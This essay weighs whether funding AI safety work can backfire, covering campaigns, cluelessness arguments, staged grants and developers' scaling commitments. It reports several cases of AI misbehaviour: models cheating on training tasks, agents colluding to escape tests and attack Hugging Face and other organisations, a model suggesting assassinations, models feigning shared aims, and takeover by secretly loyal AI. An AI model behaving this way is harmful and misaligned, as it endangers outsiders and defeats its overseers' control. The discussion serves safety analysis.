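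According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models in an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training made them behave well in conversation but not when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. So what a model has learned about the meaning of an act can affect its later behaviour. However, Tice and colleagues tried using their own examples of good behaviour against a similar spread of misbehaviour and found no benefit.

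None of this gives funders much reason to discourage writing about AI risk. Companies worried about such text can filter it out of their training data or add examples of good behaviour. In the experiment, adding examples worked better than filtering and reduced average scores on ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the added examples described an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it, so they discussed the dangers too.

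### Campaigns and the reaction to them

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (October 2025), Karnofsky explains why campaigns about AI easily make enemies. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but whatever an AI campaigner wants, some other group is trying to achieve the opposite. He adds that even a good researcher may do net harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

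In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill by state lawmaker Alex Bores that imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. That August, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political network that favours light federal regulation and opposes separate state rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Supporters of regulation responded with their own network, Public First. Its main group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

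Bores became the industry's first big target when he ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The campaign for regulation had therefore provoked a well-funded opponent, and advocates lost their best-known race despite spending almost twice as much.

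Public First's opponent, Leading the Future, then faced a backlash of its own. Brockman had already given it $25 million that year but withdrew a second donation of the same size after OpenAI staff protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In November, ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led work on state AI laws in California and Colorado. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats.

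Some of those winners may not help the industry much. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But NDTV Profit points out that access to lawmakers can help a group block a bill, which is far easier than passing one.

Advocates have also won state laws despite federal resistance, which counts against the strongest version of the backfire claim. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That September, California passed a law on the most advanced models, a year after its governor had vetoed a stricter one. In December, New York's governor signed a version of Bores' bill, and President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

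The AI industry might also have organised without provocation from safety campaigners. Companies that expect costly rules tend to lobby against them, whatever the reason for the rules. The cryptocurrency industry's political fund, for example, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than both AI networks combined, although no movement about extinction risk had provoked it.

Polarisation is harder to judge. In 2025, half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Pew polling cited in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. Politicians were further apart by the 2026 elections. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe how Democrats campaigned successfully against technology companies while much of the industry's money went to Republicans. A Republican lobbyist told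 them that the message about beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it.

This could hurt advocates of regulation even though public opinion has moved their way. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. If regulating AI becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who privately favor it may find it harder to vote for. Public First has tried to avoid this by backing candidates from both parties.

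Safety campaigners probably deserve only a small part of the credit or blame. Voters were also angry about data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. A series of cyberattacks that used AI added to the concern. Both would have been political issues even without funded safety campaigns.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Their statements don't prove that either company will slow down, but years of warnings had evidently not stopped rivals from discussing it.

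### Safer from AI, but not from its owners

If researchers learn to make AI systems do exactly what their owners want, everyone else's safety depends on the owners' intentions. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is the person or organisation the system obeys. They cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI had no plan to release that version, but a malicious owner could keep such a system for private use.

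Karnofsky worries most about a small group gaining a sudden advantage because it controls AI that does scientific research. He says a head of state could use AI to build a dominant army and watch the whole population. Someone inside an AI company, or a hacker, could also make the company's models secretly loyal to one person, who would gain control of everything that later depended on them, perhaps including the armed forces. A plotter today needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone, but an obedient AI could replace them all.

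He guesses that a takeover by people is less likely than one by AI, but perhaps not by much, and that it could be worse because people can be vindictive. He therefore thinks the safety community has focused a little too much on AI escaping control.

Toner is concerned about the measures people propose to prevent loss of control. Advanced AI already favours the rich because developing it takes so much computing power. Strict rules can add to that advantage if only the largest companies can afford to comply. Some safety advocates welcome having fewer developers, since two companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten and a regulator can watch them more closely. Toner sees the logic, but if the plan works, a handful of people will control an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks history shows that this usually ends badly for everyone else.

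Whether a safety policy does more harm than good can depend on the risk of losing control of AI, and estimates of that risk differ enormously. Suppose a government allows only two companies to develop the most advanced AI. This cuts the risk of losing control by a quarter but adds two percentage points to the risk that a small group seizes power, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% will think the policy removes 12.5 points of risk and adds 2, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will think it removes only 0.025 points and adds the same 2. The policy does more good than harm only if the risk of losing control is above 8%, so people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure should disagree about it.

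Toner doesn't favour spreading AI as widely as possible either, because she takes both dangers seriously. She prefers measures that reduce at least one without worsening the other, such as requiring companies to disclose more, giving governments more technical expertise, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and diseases, and studying how AI systems work. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds research on detecting hidden goals in models, which could reveal both planted loyalties and goals that emerged by accident. Karnofsky suggests that companies record every change to a model's training and require several people to approve it, so that even the chief executive can't change the model's loyalties alone. He also wants models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, though he worries that a model trained to report its users would sometimes accuse innocent people.

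These proposals answer much of the objection to technical research. They work less well for laws, because most AI policy centralises or decentralises power, and Karnofsky thinks such policies have close to a 50% chance of doing harm. He also expects a typical safety project to be only slightly more likely to improve the future over billions of years than to harm it, with odds closer than 51 to 49. For effects over the next few decades, he accepts that Wiblin's figure of about 60 to 40 is more reasonable.

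Karnofsky still thinks the work is worth doing, partly because the errors of many projects can cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the projects are independent, 1,000 of them have about a 73% chance of doing good overall, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. If they all depend on the same assumption, the chance stays at 51% however many there are. Toner worries about groupthink in AI safety and values colleagues from outside its social circle. The field also has a few large funders, so it would be unwise to count on much independence.

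### Tests that caused real incidents

In 2026, some tests for dangerous abilities hurt outsiders.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing models that it did not intend to release. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Jackson and Ford also report that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice what was happening, beginning in late May.

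OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs, and called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world" (ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). It promised to isolate its test environments better, limit their internet access, restrict access to its models and use more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines whether difficult tasks without a safe way out contributed to the agents' behaviour.

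Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. In August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These steps may have prevented further incidents, but they also interrupted the tests people use to learn what the models can do.

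Britain's AI Security Institute used only simulated targets to show that testers can find dangerous behaviour in a model without endangering anyone. In September, it reported that a version of GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

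The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did real harm and would not have happened when they did without the tests. They don't show that testing raises risk overall. Companies also give their models tools and difficult goals in training and ordinary use, so the same tendencies could have appeared later, with customers' systems at stake and fewer people watching. The tests also led to specific repairs. But a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous during testing too, and that risk will grow as models become more capable unless containment improves at least as fast.

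Both companies were responsible for the test setups that failed, so these cases are weak evidence against grants to outside testers. But an outside laboratory could make the same mistakes and may have a smaller security team. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which depend on donations, to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently, so donors' money also helped people learn from it.

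## Is there reason to act when long-run effects are unknown?

A safety grant could still matter in a thousand years if it helps prevent or cause human extinction. Nobody can foresee most of what happens in between. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for saying whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

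In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the example of helping an old woman across the road to show that even trivial acts have enormous effects that nobody can predict. The help delays both people by a few seconds, which then delays everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay changes which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

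These effects don't cancel out in practice. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. But for every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping, and the helper can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

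Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children from malaria may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding for health care may also make governments less likely to provide care themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

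*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even if she is right, much safety funding seems to involve complex cluelessness, because the reasons to expect harm are as specific as the reasons to expect good. A training method can make models both safer and more profitable, and a test can find a fault or give false reassurance.

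Holden Karnofsky gives further examples in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire. An exciting line of alignment research might fail after drawing people away from one that would have worked. Research that succeeds might keep humans in charge forever when AI systems with better values would have governed more wisely. Even giving a government more options could backfire, because nobody knows who will be in power when it uses them.

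Uncertainty about long-run effects matters more for some grants than for others. Protecting models from theft has a clear benefit and fewer obvious ways to backfire, while a law that limits who may build advanced AI could have large effects, both good and bad.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Suppose a grant is worth +10 if it helps and −8 if it backfires. If *p* is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

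10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8.

The expected value is positive if *p* is above about 44%. A funder who puts *p* at 50% gets an expected value of +1 and should make the grant if the alternative is worth zero. But the funder may have no good reason to choose 50% over 40% or 60%. If the evidence supports anything from 35% to 65%, the expected value could be anywhere from −1.7 to +3.7.

Some philosophers think that a rational person in this position should not pick a single probability. They represent the person's beliefs by the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows, so they need a new rule for making decisions. The table compares five rules when the only alternative is to do nothing, which for simplicity is worth zero.

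| Rule | Verdict on the grant |
|---|---|
| Pick a best estimate, here 50%, and choose the higher expected value | Fund it |
| Reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Funding and refusing are both allowed |
| Accept an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range | Neither is allowed |
| Treat what is allowed as unsettled wherever the probabilities disagree | No definite answer |
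| Compare the options at their worst expected values | Refuse it |

Greaves tentatively thinks the fourth rule best matches the discomfort people feel in such cases. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, focuses on the second, which decision theorists call the maximality rule. He claims only that it is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct. He thinks the worst-case rule is far too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason.

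Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for about $4,500, and Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a sick child. The Against Malaria Foundation is obviously better if only the immediate effects count. But each donation might also slightly change the chance of human extinction, and so much depends on humanity's survival that even a tiny change could outweigh every other effect. If Make-A-Wish comes out better under even one reasonable set of probabilities, the rule allows a donor who only wants to do the most good to choose it.

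He expects work on AI risk to do no better. Its supporters aim directly at the long-run future, but they have no good evidence that their projects improve it, and they can't wait centuries to find out. He therefore doubts that reason requires anyone to fund such work.

Under this rule, though, a funder who can't tell whether a project is good can still tell that one way of running it is better than another. Suppose a cheap precaution adds 0.5 to the grant's value whether it helps or backfires, so that its expected value runs from −1.2 to +4.2. The new range overlaps with the old one, but the improved grant is better at every probability, so the rule forbids the original version.

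The rule also has a known flaw, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a funder puts the chance of strict AI regulation at 35% to 65%. One project gains 15 if regulation comes and loses 10 if it doesn't. A second loses 10 if regulation comes and gains 15 if it doesn't. Each has an expected value between −1.25 and +6.25, so the rule lets the funder refuse both, one after the other, even though the two together are certain to gain 5. A funder can avoid this mistake by choosing its whole portfolio at once, because funding both projects is better than funding neither at every probability.

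### Effects nobody has thought of

On Mogensen's view, research could still narrow a range until it lies entirely on one side of zero. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, part of a series of forum posts, that this would not be enough, because a grant's most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of.

His argument has three premises. First, to be justified in preferring one act to another because it does more good overall, we need reason to think that we would give it the higher expected value if we could take every consequence into account. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding of effects on the whole future is always that coarse. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds.

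In the example, suppose research establishes that the grant has a 65% chance of helping, which gives it an expected value of +3.7. If the effects nobody has thought of could reasonably have an expected value anywhere from −5 to +5, the total lies between −1.3 and +8.7, and more research on the known effects can't determine whether it is positive or negative.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues against counting unknown effects as zero just because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. When we discover a new effect, he says, we learn something about those still undiscovered, so we can't assume that the good and bad ones balance out. The effects people have noticed are also a biased sample, since people tend to think of possibilities that interest them. He therefore recommends suspending judgement, which is different from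 treating all acts as equally good and leaves other reasons to act in place, such as honesty and compassion.

The argument from new discoveries is weaker than it looks, because an estimate can be reasonable even if later evidence will change it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is right to start with a 50% chance of heads, though a few tosses will change that number. Bias in the sample of known effects is a better reason for doubt. Researchers have found many ways for safety work to backfire, which could mean that many more remain, or that critics looked for harms first and overlooked benefits. When a commenter said that funders could correct for any known bias, DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions.

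Others attack his first premise. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* argues that we could learn indirectly what a better-informed evaluator would conclude. Patients do this when they trust a doctor about a drug they don't understand. This works for patients because doctors have seen what the drug did to other people, but nobody has comparable experience of the next thousand years.

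### Using a single best estimate

The most common reply is that a funder has to decide anyway, so it should act on the most reasonable estimate. Greaves accepts that this may be right. Mogensen calls it naive because he thinks it understates our ignorance. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) describes this disagreement. In remarks that DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis defends best estimates on practical grounds. People guess better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks that similar reasoning gives better-than-nothing guesses about which acts do more good.

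A critic of DiGiovanni adds that people often have good reasons they can't spell out. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell that a statement is true long before anyone proves it.

These arguments are good for decisions whose results people eventually see. Forecasters learn how their questions turned out, and mathematicians sometimes get a proof. A funder can find out whether a laboratory built its test and whether a company used it. But the funder will probably never find out whether the test made extinction less likely, and accuracy on short-run questions has so far been almost no guide to whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

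A single probability estimate also doesn't show how much the decision depends on it. In the example, one careful funder might choose 50% and make the grant, while another might choose 40%, get an expected value of −0.8 and refuse. Both can act on their estimates, but neither should be confident that the other is wrong.

The number is still useful for working out the value of information. If the true chance of helping is equally likely to be 35% or 65%, learning the correct figure is worth up to 0.85, nearly as much as the grant itself, because the funder could then refuse the grant if the chance is 35%.

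### Inaction and other causes

Refusing a grant has unknown long-run effects too. The researchers may take jobs at an AI company, and the money will go to something else or sit in an investment fund that owns shares in chipmakers. Greaves points out that governments face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, as does anyone choosing a job or deciding whether to have children. Most people don't consider themselves paralysed by these choices.

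This fully answers anyone who thinks cluelessness is a reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni would agree, since his argument gives inaction no advantage either. But it doesn't give a reason to fund safety work. If the doubt applies equally to every cause, we also can't argue that safety deserves money on the grounds that its long-run effects are much better than those of mosquito nets.

DiGiovanni thinks everyday choices don't have this problem. We know a sandwich is very unlikely to kill us, because we understand roughly how food works and have eaten thousands of sandwiches. His critic objects that we can't put a limit on what we don't know about sandwiches either, so we have to trust our judgement there too.

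The critic is right that there is no sharp boundary, and much safety work lies somewhere in between. But the difference in evidence is large. Projects that find flaws in this year's models have a track record of repairs, while projects meant to shape civilisation after human-level AI have no track record.

### Counting only effects in the near term

A funder could instead set aside the effects it can't evaluate and act on the rest. DiGiovanni calls this bracketing in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Safety funding might still be justified under this approach, because an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today.

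Spending $5 million on mosquito nets would save about 1,100 lives, at $4,500 each. A catastrophe that killed everyone would end about 8 billion lives. A $5 million safety grant would therefore save as many lives in expectation as the nets if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about one in seven million, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at a few per cent this century could easily believe that a good grant does this.

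However, a funder who leaves out the distant future still has to work out whether the grant lowers or raises the risk. Most of the ways safety work could backfire, such as faster AI development or a premature release, would take effect within the same few decades as the benefits. Bracketing therefore strengthens the case for mosquito nets more than the case for safety work, and DiGiovanni thinks it arguably favours near-term causes. He also objects that a funder's choice of which effects to group together before setting some aside seems arbitrary.

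The reply works best for safety projects whose benefits people can check soon. If a grant helps hospitals withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks, the funder can count the attacks that failed, and those results may justify the money without any claim about extinction.

### Effects that fade with time

Perhaps the distant future matters less to a decision than it seems, because the influence of any act fades. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019) examines this possibility. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run. Its supporters point out that the future could be vast, but our ability to predict our effects on it shrinks as we look further ahead. Tarsney asks whether that ability shrinks faster than the potential stakes grow.

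He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would yield 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research to prevent pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives. The benefit of the research lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. For instance, a war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. If such events have a constant yearly chance *r*, the probability that the benefit is still there after *t* years is roughly

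*e*^(−*rt*).

The table gives the highest *r* at which the research does more expected good than the health work, according to Thornley's *Summary* of a later version of the paper. At that rate, the benefit has a 50% chance of lasting for the time shown in the last column.

| Assumption about the future | Highest yearly chance | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other star systems | 0.0135% | about 5,000 years |
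| People stay on Earth | 0.0000012% | about 58 million years |
| People stay on Earth, with a more effective project and at least 100 times today's value | about 0.6% | about 115 years |

Tarsney considers 0.0135% near the high end of plausible rates, so the research is probably the better choice if people settle other stars. If they stay on Earth, it is probably the worse choice unless he relaxes his other assumptions, which he deliberately made unfavourable to longtermism. In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, for example, he assumes that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe over the next thousand years by only two in a hundred trillion. Even a small chance of settling the stars can make the research look far better on average, but that result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and many people distrust such calculations.

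The model is a good answer to the claim that nobody can affect the far future enough for it to matter. It is much weaker against complex cluelessness because it assumes that the research lowers the risk. Tarsney notes that the research could in principle raise the risk, and the same calculation would then show an enormous expected harm.

Fading doesn't change the sign either if it affects benefits and harms equally. If the grant worth +10 or −8 loses half its effect, it is worth +5 or −4, and it still breaks even at a 44% chance of helping. Fading would make a funder more confident only if the possible harms faded faster than the benefits. But a grant's worst possible harm is making extinction more likely, and extinction lasts just as long whether a grant causes it or fails to prevent it.

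### What grant-makers say

People who give out safety funding are often less sure that it does good than their supporters expect. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told a potential donor that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would do more good than harm. The manager personally doubted that any action meant to improve the long-run future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing so. The figure would be lower for someone who thought extinction within the next few decades was unlikely. Karnofsky's estimate for typical safety projects over the next few decades is similar, at about 60%.

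The manager gave two main reasons. First, a grant usually has to succeed at many steps, such as persuading a senator to support a bill, getting the right version passed and having it affect the right models. Second, the manager thought people in the same community had probably caused some of the worst accelerations of AI in the previous decade, mostly by founding or funding AI companies. The manager also warned against trusting the exact percentages, and considered anything from slightly above 50% to about 90% defensible.

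Another participant in the discussion claimed that most people in effective altruism were almost certain their work was good for the long-run future. A third said very few were, and thought people were confident only that their work was worth doing given what they knew, which is compatible with a large chance of harm.

### When a 55% chance is enough

In the example, a 55% chance of helping gives an expected value of 18 × 0.55 − 8 = +1.9. The funder needs good reason to think that the chance is above 44%, but doesn't need to be confident that the grant will help. A range of 50% to 60% would justify the grant under most of the rules in the table, since the grant's expected value would be between +1 and +2.8. The wider range of 35% to 65% might not, even though its upper end is higher.

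The same 55% chance of helping would not be enough if backfiring did much more damage. With a benefit of 10, the expected value falls to zero when the harm reaches about 12, and a harm of 15 makes it −1.25. Some funders think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. A funder who counts the harm of 8 as if it were 12 would get an expected value of only +0.1.

A funder should also compare a grant with the alternatives. A project certain to be worth 2 is better than a grant with an expected value of 1.9. And a funder shouldn't rely on 55% if it can't explain why the chance isn't 40%, because the decision would then depend entirely on which number it chose.

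Spreading the money over many grants may not help much either. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund warned that grants often depend on the same view of the world, and that one terrible grant could outweigh the rest. A hundred grants like the one in the example, each with a 55% chance of helping, would do 190 units of good on average, so one that did 200 units of harm would more than cancel it. At the time, the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to identify the worst, though it was working on this.

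## How can a funder limit the damage of being wrong?

A funder that can't become much more certain about a grant can still arrange its spending so that a mistake does less damage. Some precautions protect against a wrong forecast, and others against a grant that does harm. All of them have drawbacks, and few have a track record in safety funding.

### Spreading grants over early and late arrival

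A funder who prepares for only one date loses much of the benefit if human-level AI arrives at a different time. In the earlier example, the quick project was worth 10 units if AI came soon and 4 if it came late, and the training programme was worth 2 and 9. If AI is equally likely to come soon or late, spending everything on the quick project yields 7 units on average. Splitting the money evenly between the two yields 6 if AI comes soon and 6.5 if it comes late. The split raises the worst result from 4 to 6 but lowers the average from 7 to 6.25.

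This assumes that half the money buys half the benefit. Often it buys more, because a project hires its best people first. If the benefit grows with the square root of the money, half the budget buys 71% of the full benefit. Splitting the budget then yields 8.5 units if AI comes soon and 9.2 if it comes late, so it beats the quick project on average as well as in the worst case.

A small funder doesn't need to hedge within its own budget. If most other funders are preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, it can make the field better balanced by putting all its money into work that assumes a later arrival.

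A funder who spreads money may also pay for projects that cancel each other out. For example, a campaign to restrict advanced AI to a few licensed companies may undo a project that helps small developers catch up. Funding both makes sense only if, whichever view is right, the project based on it does more good than the other does harm. Diversifying over when advanced AI might arrive is safer than diversifying over opposing policies since, for example, a quick safeguard doesn't undo a doctoral programme.

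### Paying in stages

A funder can pay for the start of a project and decide whether to fund the rest after seeing some results. Suppose a $3 million project has a 50% chance of working, and the funder can tell whether it will work after spending $500,000. Funding every such project in full costs an average of $6 million per success. Stopping the failures early reduces the average cost to $1.75 million per project, or $3.5 million per success.

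Researchers who have only six months of guaranteed pay may leave for an AI company. If the funder loses a fifth of the good projects this way, each success costs $3.75 million, which is still cheaper than paying for everything. A laboratory may also choose work that looks good at the first review. The funder can reduce both problems by guaranteeing salaries for the whole period and making only the project's expansion conditional.

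Venture capitalists routinely pay start-ups in stages, but nobody seems to have compared staged and unstaged safety grants. And staging limits only what the funder spends. Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI over three years and set questions to consider at renewal, but the grant's still-disputed effects continued long after the last payment.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

An if-then commitment states in advance what someone will do when a measured capability appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The "if", or tripwire, is a model's ability to give someone with a college education but no deep expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. Karnofsky suggests defining "substantial" as above 10%, for a person with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

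Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined people from getting this help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

A rule that takes effect when a capability arrives doesn't depend on predicting the date correctly. People can agree on the rule even if some expect the capability next year and others never expect it.

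The rule still needs a short-range forecast, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose they take six months and a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in six months, so work on the safeguards must start when it reaches about 50 hours. If it doubles every 131 days, work can start at about 61 hours. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer of this sort, but the company removed it in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure.

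### What happened to the developers' commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

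Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist, and the policy required them before the company could release more capable models.

The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

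The threshold for automated AI research has the same problem. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to reach it is if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had sped up by between 1.5 and 2.8 times, which leaves unclear whether it had doubled, even if METR used the same baseline as the policy. Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April and July.

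In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe enough. Otherwise, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

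Neither condition is likely to hold often. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading company is ahead by two months or less, and companies rarely know enough about one another's safeguards.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who now expect the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to overtake the company.

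A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic decided that an early ability of models to copy themselves and survive unaided should lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that ability dangerous enough. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* instead proposes that companies follow the rules people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Models have since done this or come close. It would be a mistake to ignore everything researchers have learned since 2020, but the post identifies a real weakness. When a company rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or just wants to continue development.

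*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI has since described a halt to training and testing its most capable models as damaging to its competitive position, and says it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

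On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the training delay was proactive, not a response to any particular danger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. So investors may punish caution less than companies fear, though one day's share price is weak evidence.

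So a company may pause without a binding pledge, and a pledge may not last until it is needed. OpenAI's August pause followed an accident, and Anthropic's rested on its leaders' judgement. Neither is a good substitute for a tripwire, because a pause prompted by an accident comes after some of the harm is done, and leaders can change their minds.

Anthropic's pledge worked when the company could meet the requirement alone without losing too much, but failed when the evidence was unclear and the loss from keeping the pledge depended on rivals. A foundation is better placed because it loses no customers by keeping a promise about its own money. It could, for example, reserve $5 million for hospital security and promise to release the money within 30 days if the AI Security Institute finds that a model can break into a typical hospital network. The promise should state who settles any dispute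 over the finding.

Someone other than the person making a promise should be able to check whether its trigger has been met. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model passes a set level of capability, measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

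### Choosing work with few harmful side effects

Guest and colleagues advise public and charitable funders to favour alignment work that greatly reduces large risks relative to how much more useful it makes AI. Such work is less likely to speed up AI. It is also less likely to crowd out companies' own work, because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness.

Their examples include training models not to seek unnecessary power, making them less deceptive, detecting when a model starts to behave in new ways, and building small models with dangerous faults to study them. Experts disagree about which projects have the best ratio, and a funder with a lot of money will run out of the best ones.

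The ratio is useful for screening projects but poor for choosing among those that pass. Suppose one project reduces risk directly by 2 units and adds 1 unit of usefulness, while another at the same price reduces risk by 10 and adds 6. The first has the better ratio. But if each unit of usefulness adds half a unit of risk by speeding up AI, the first project has a net benefit of 1.5 and the second has 7. The first is better only if each unit of usefulness adds more than 1.6 units of risk. A funder who follows the ratio strictly can also end up favouring safeguards that no company wants to adopt.

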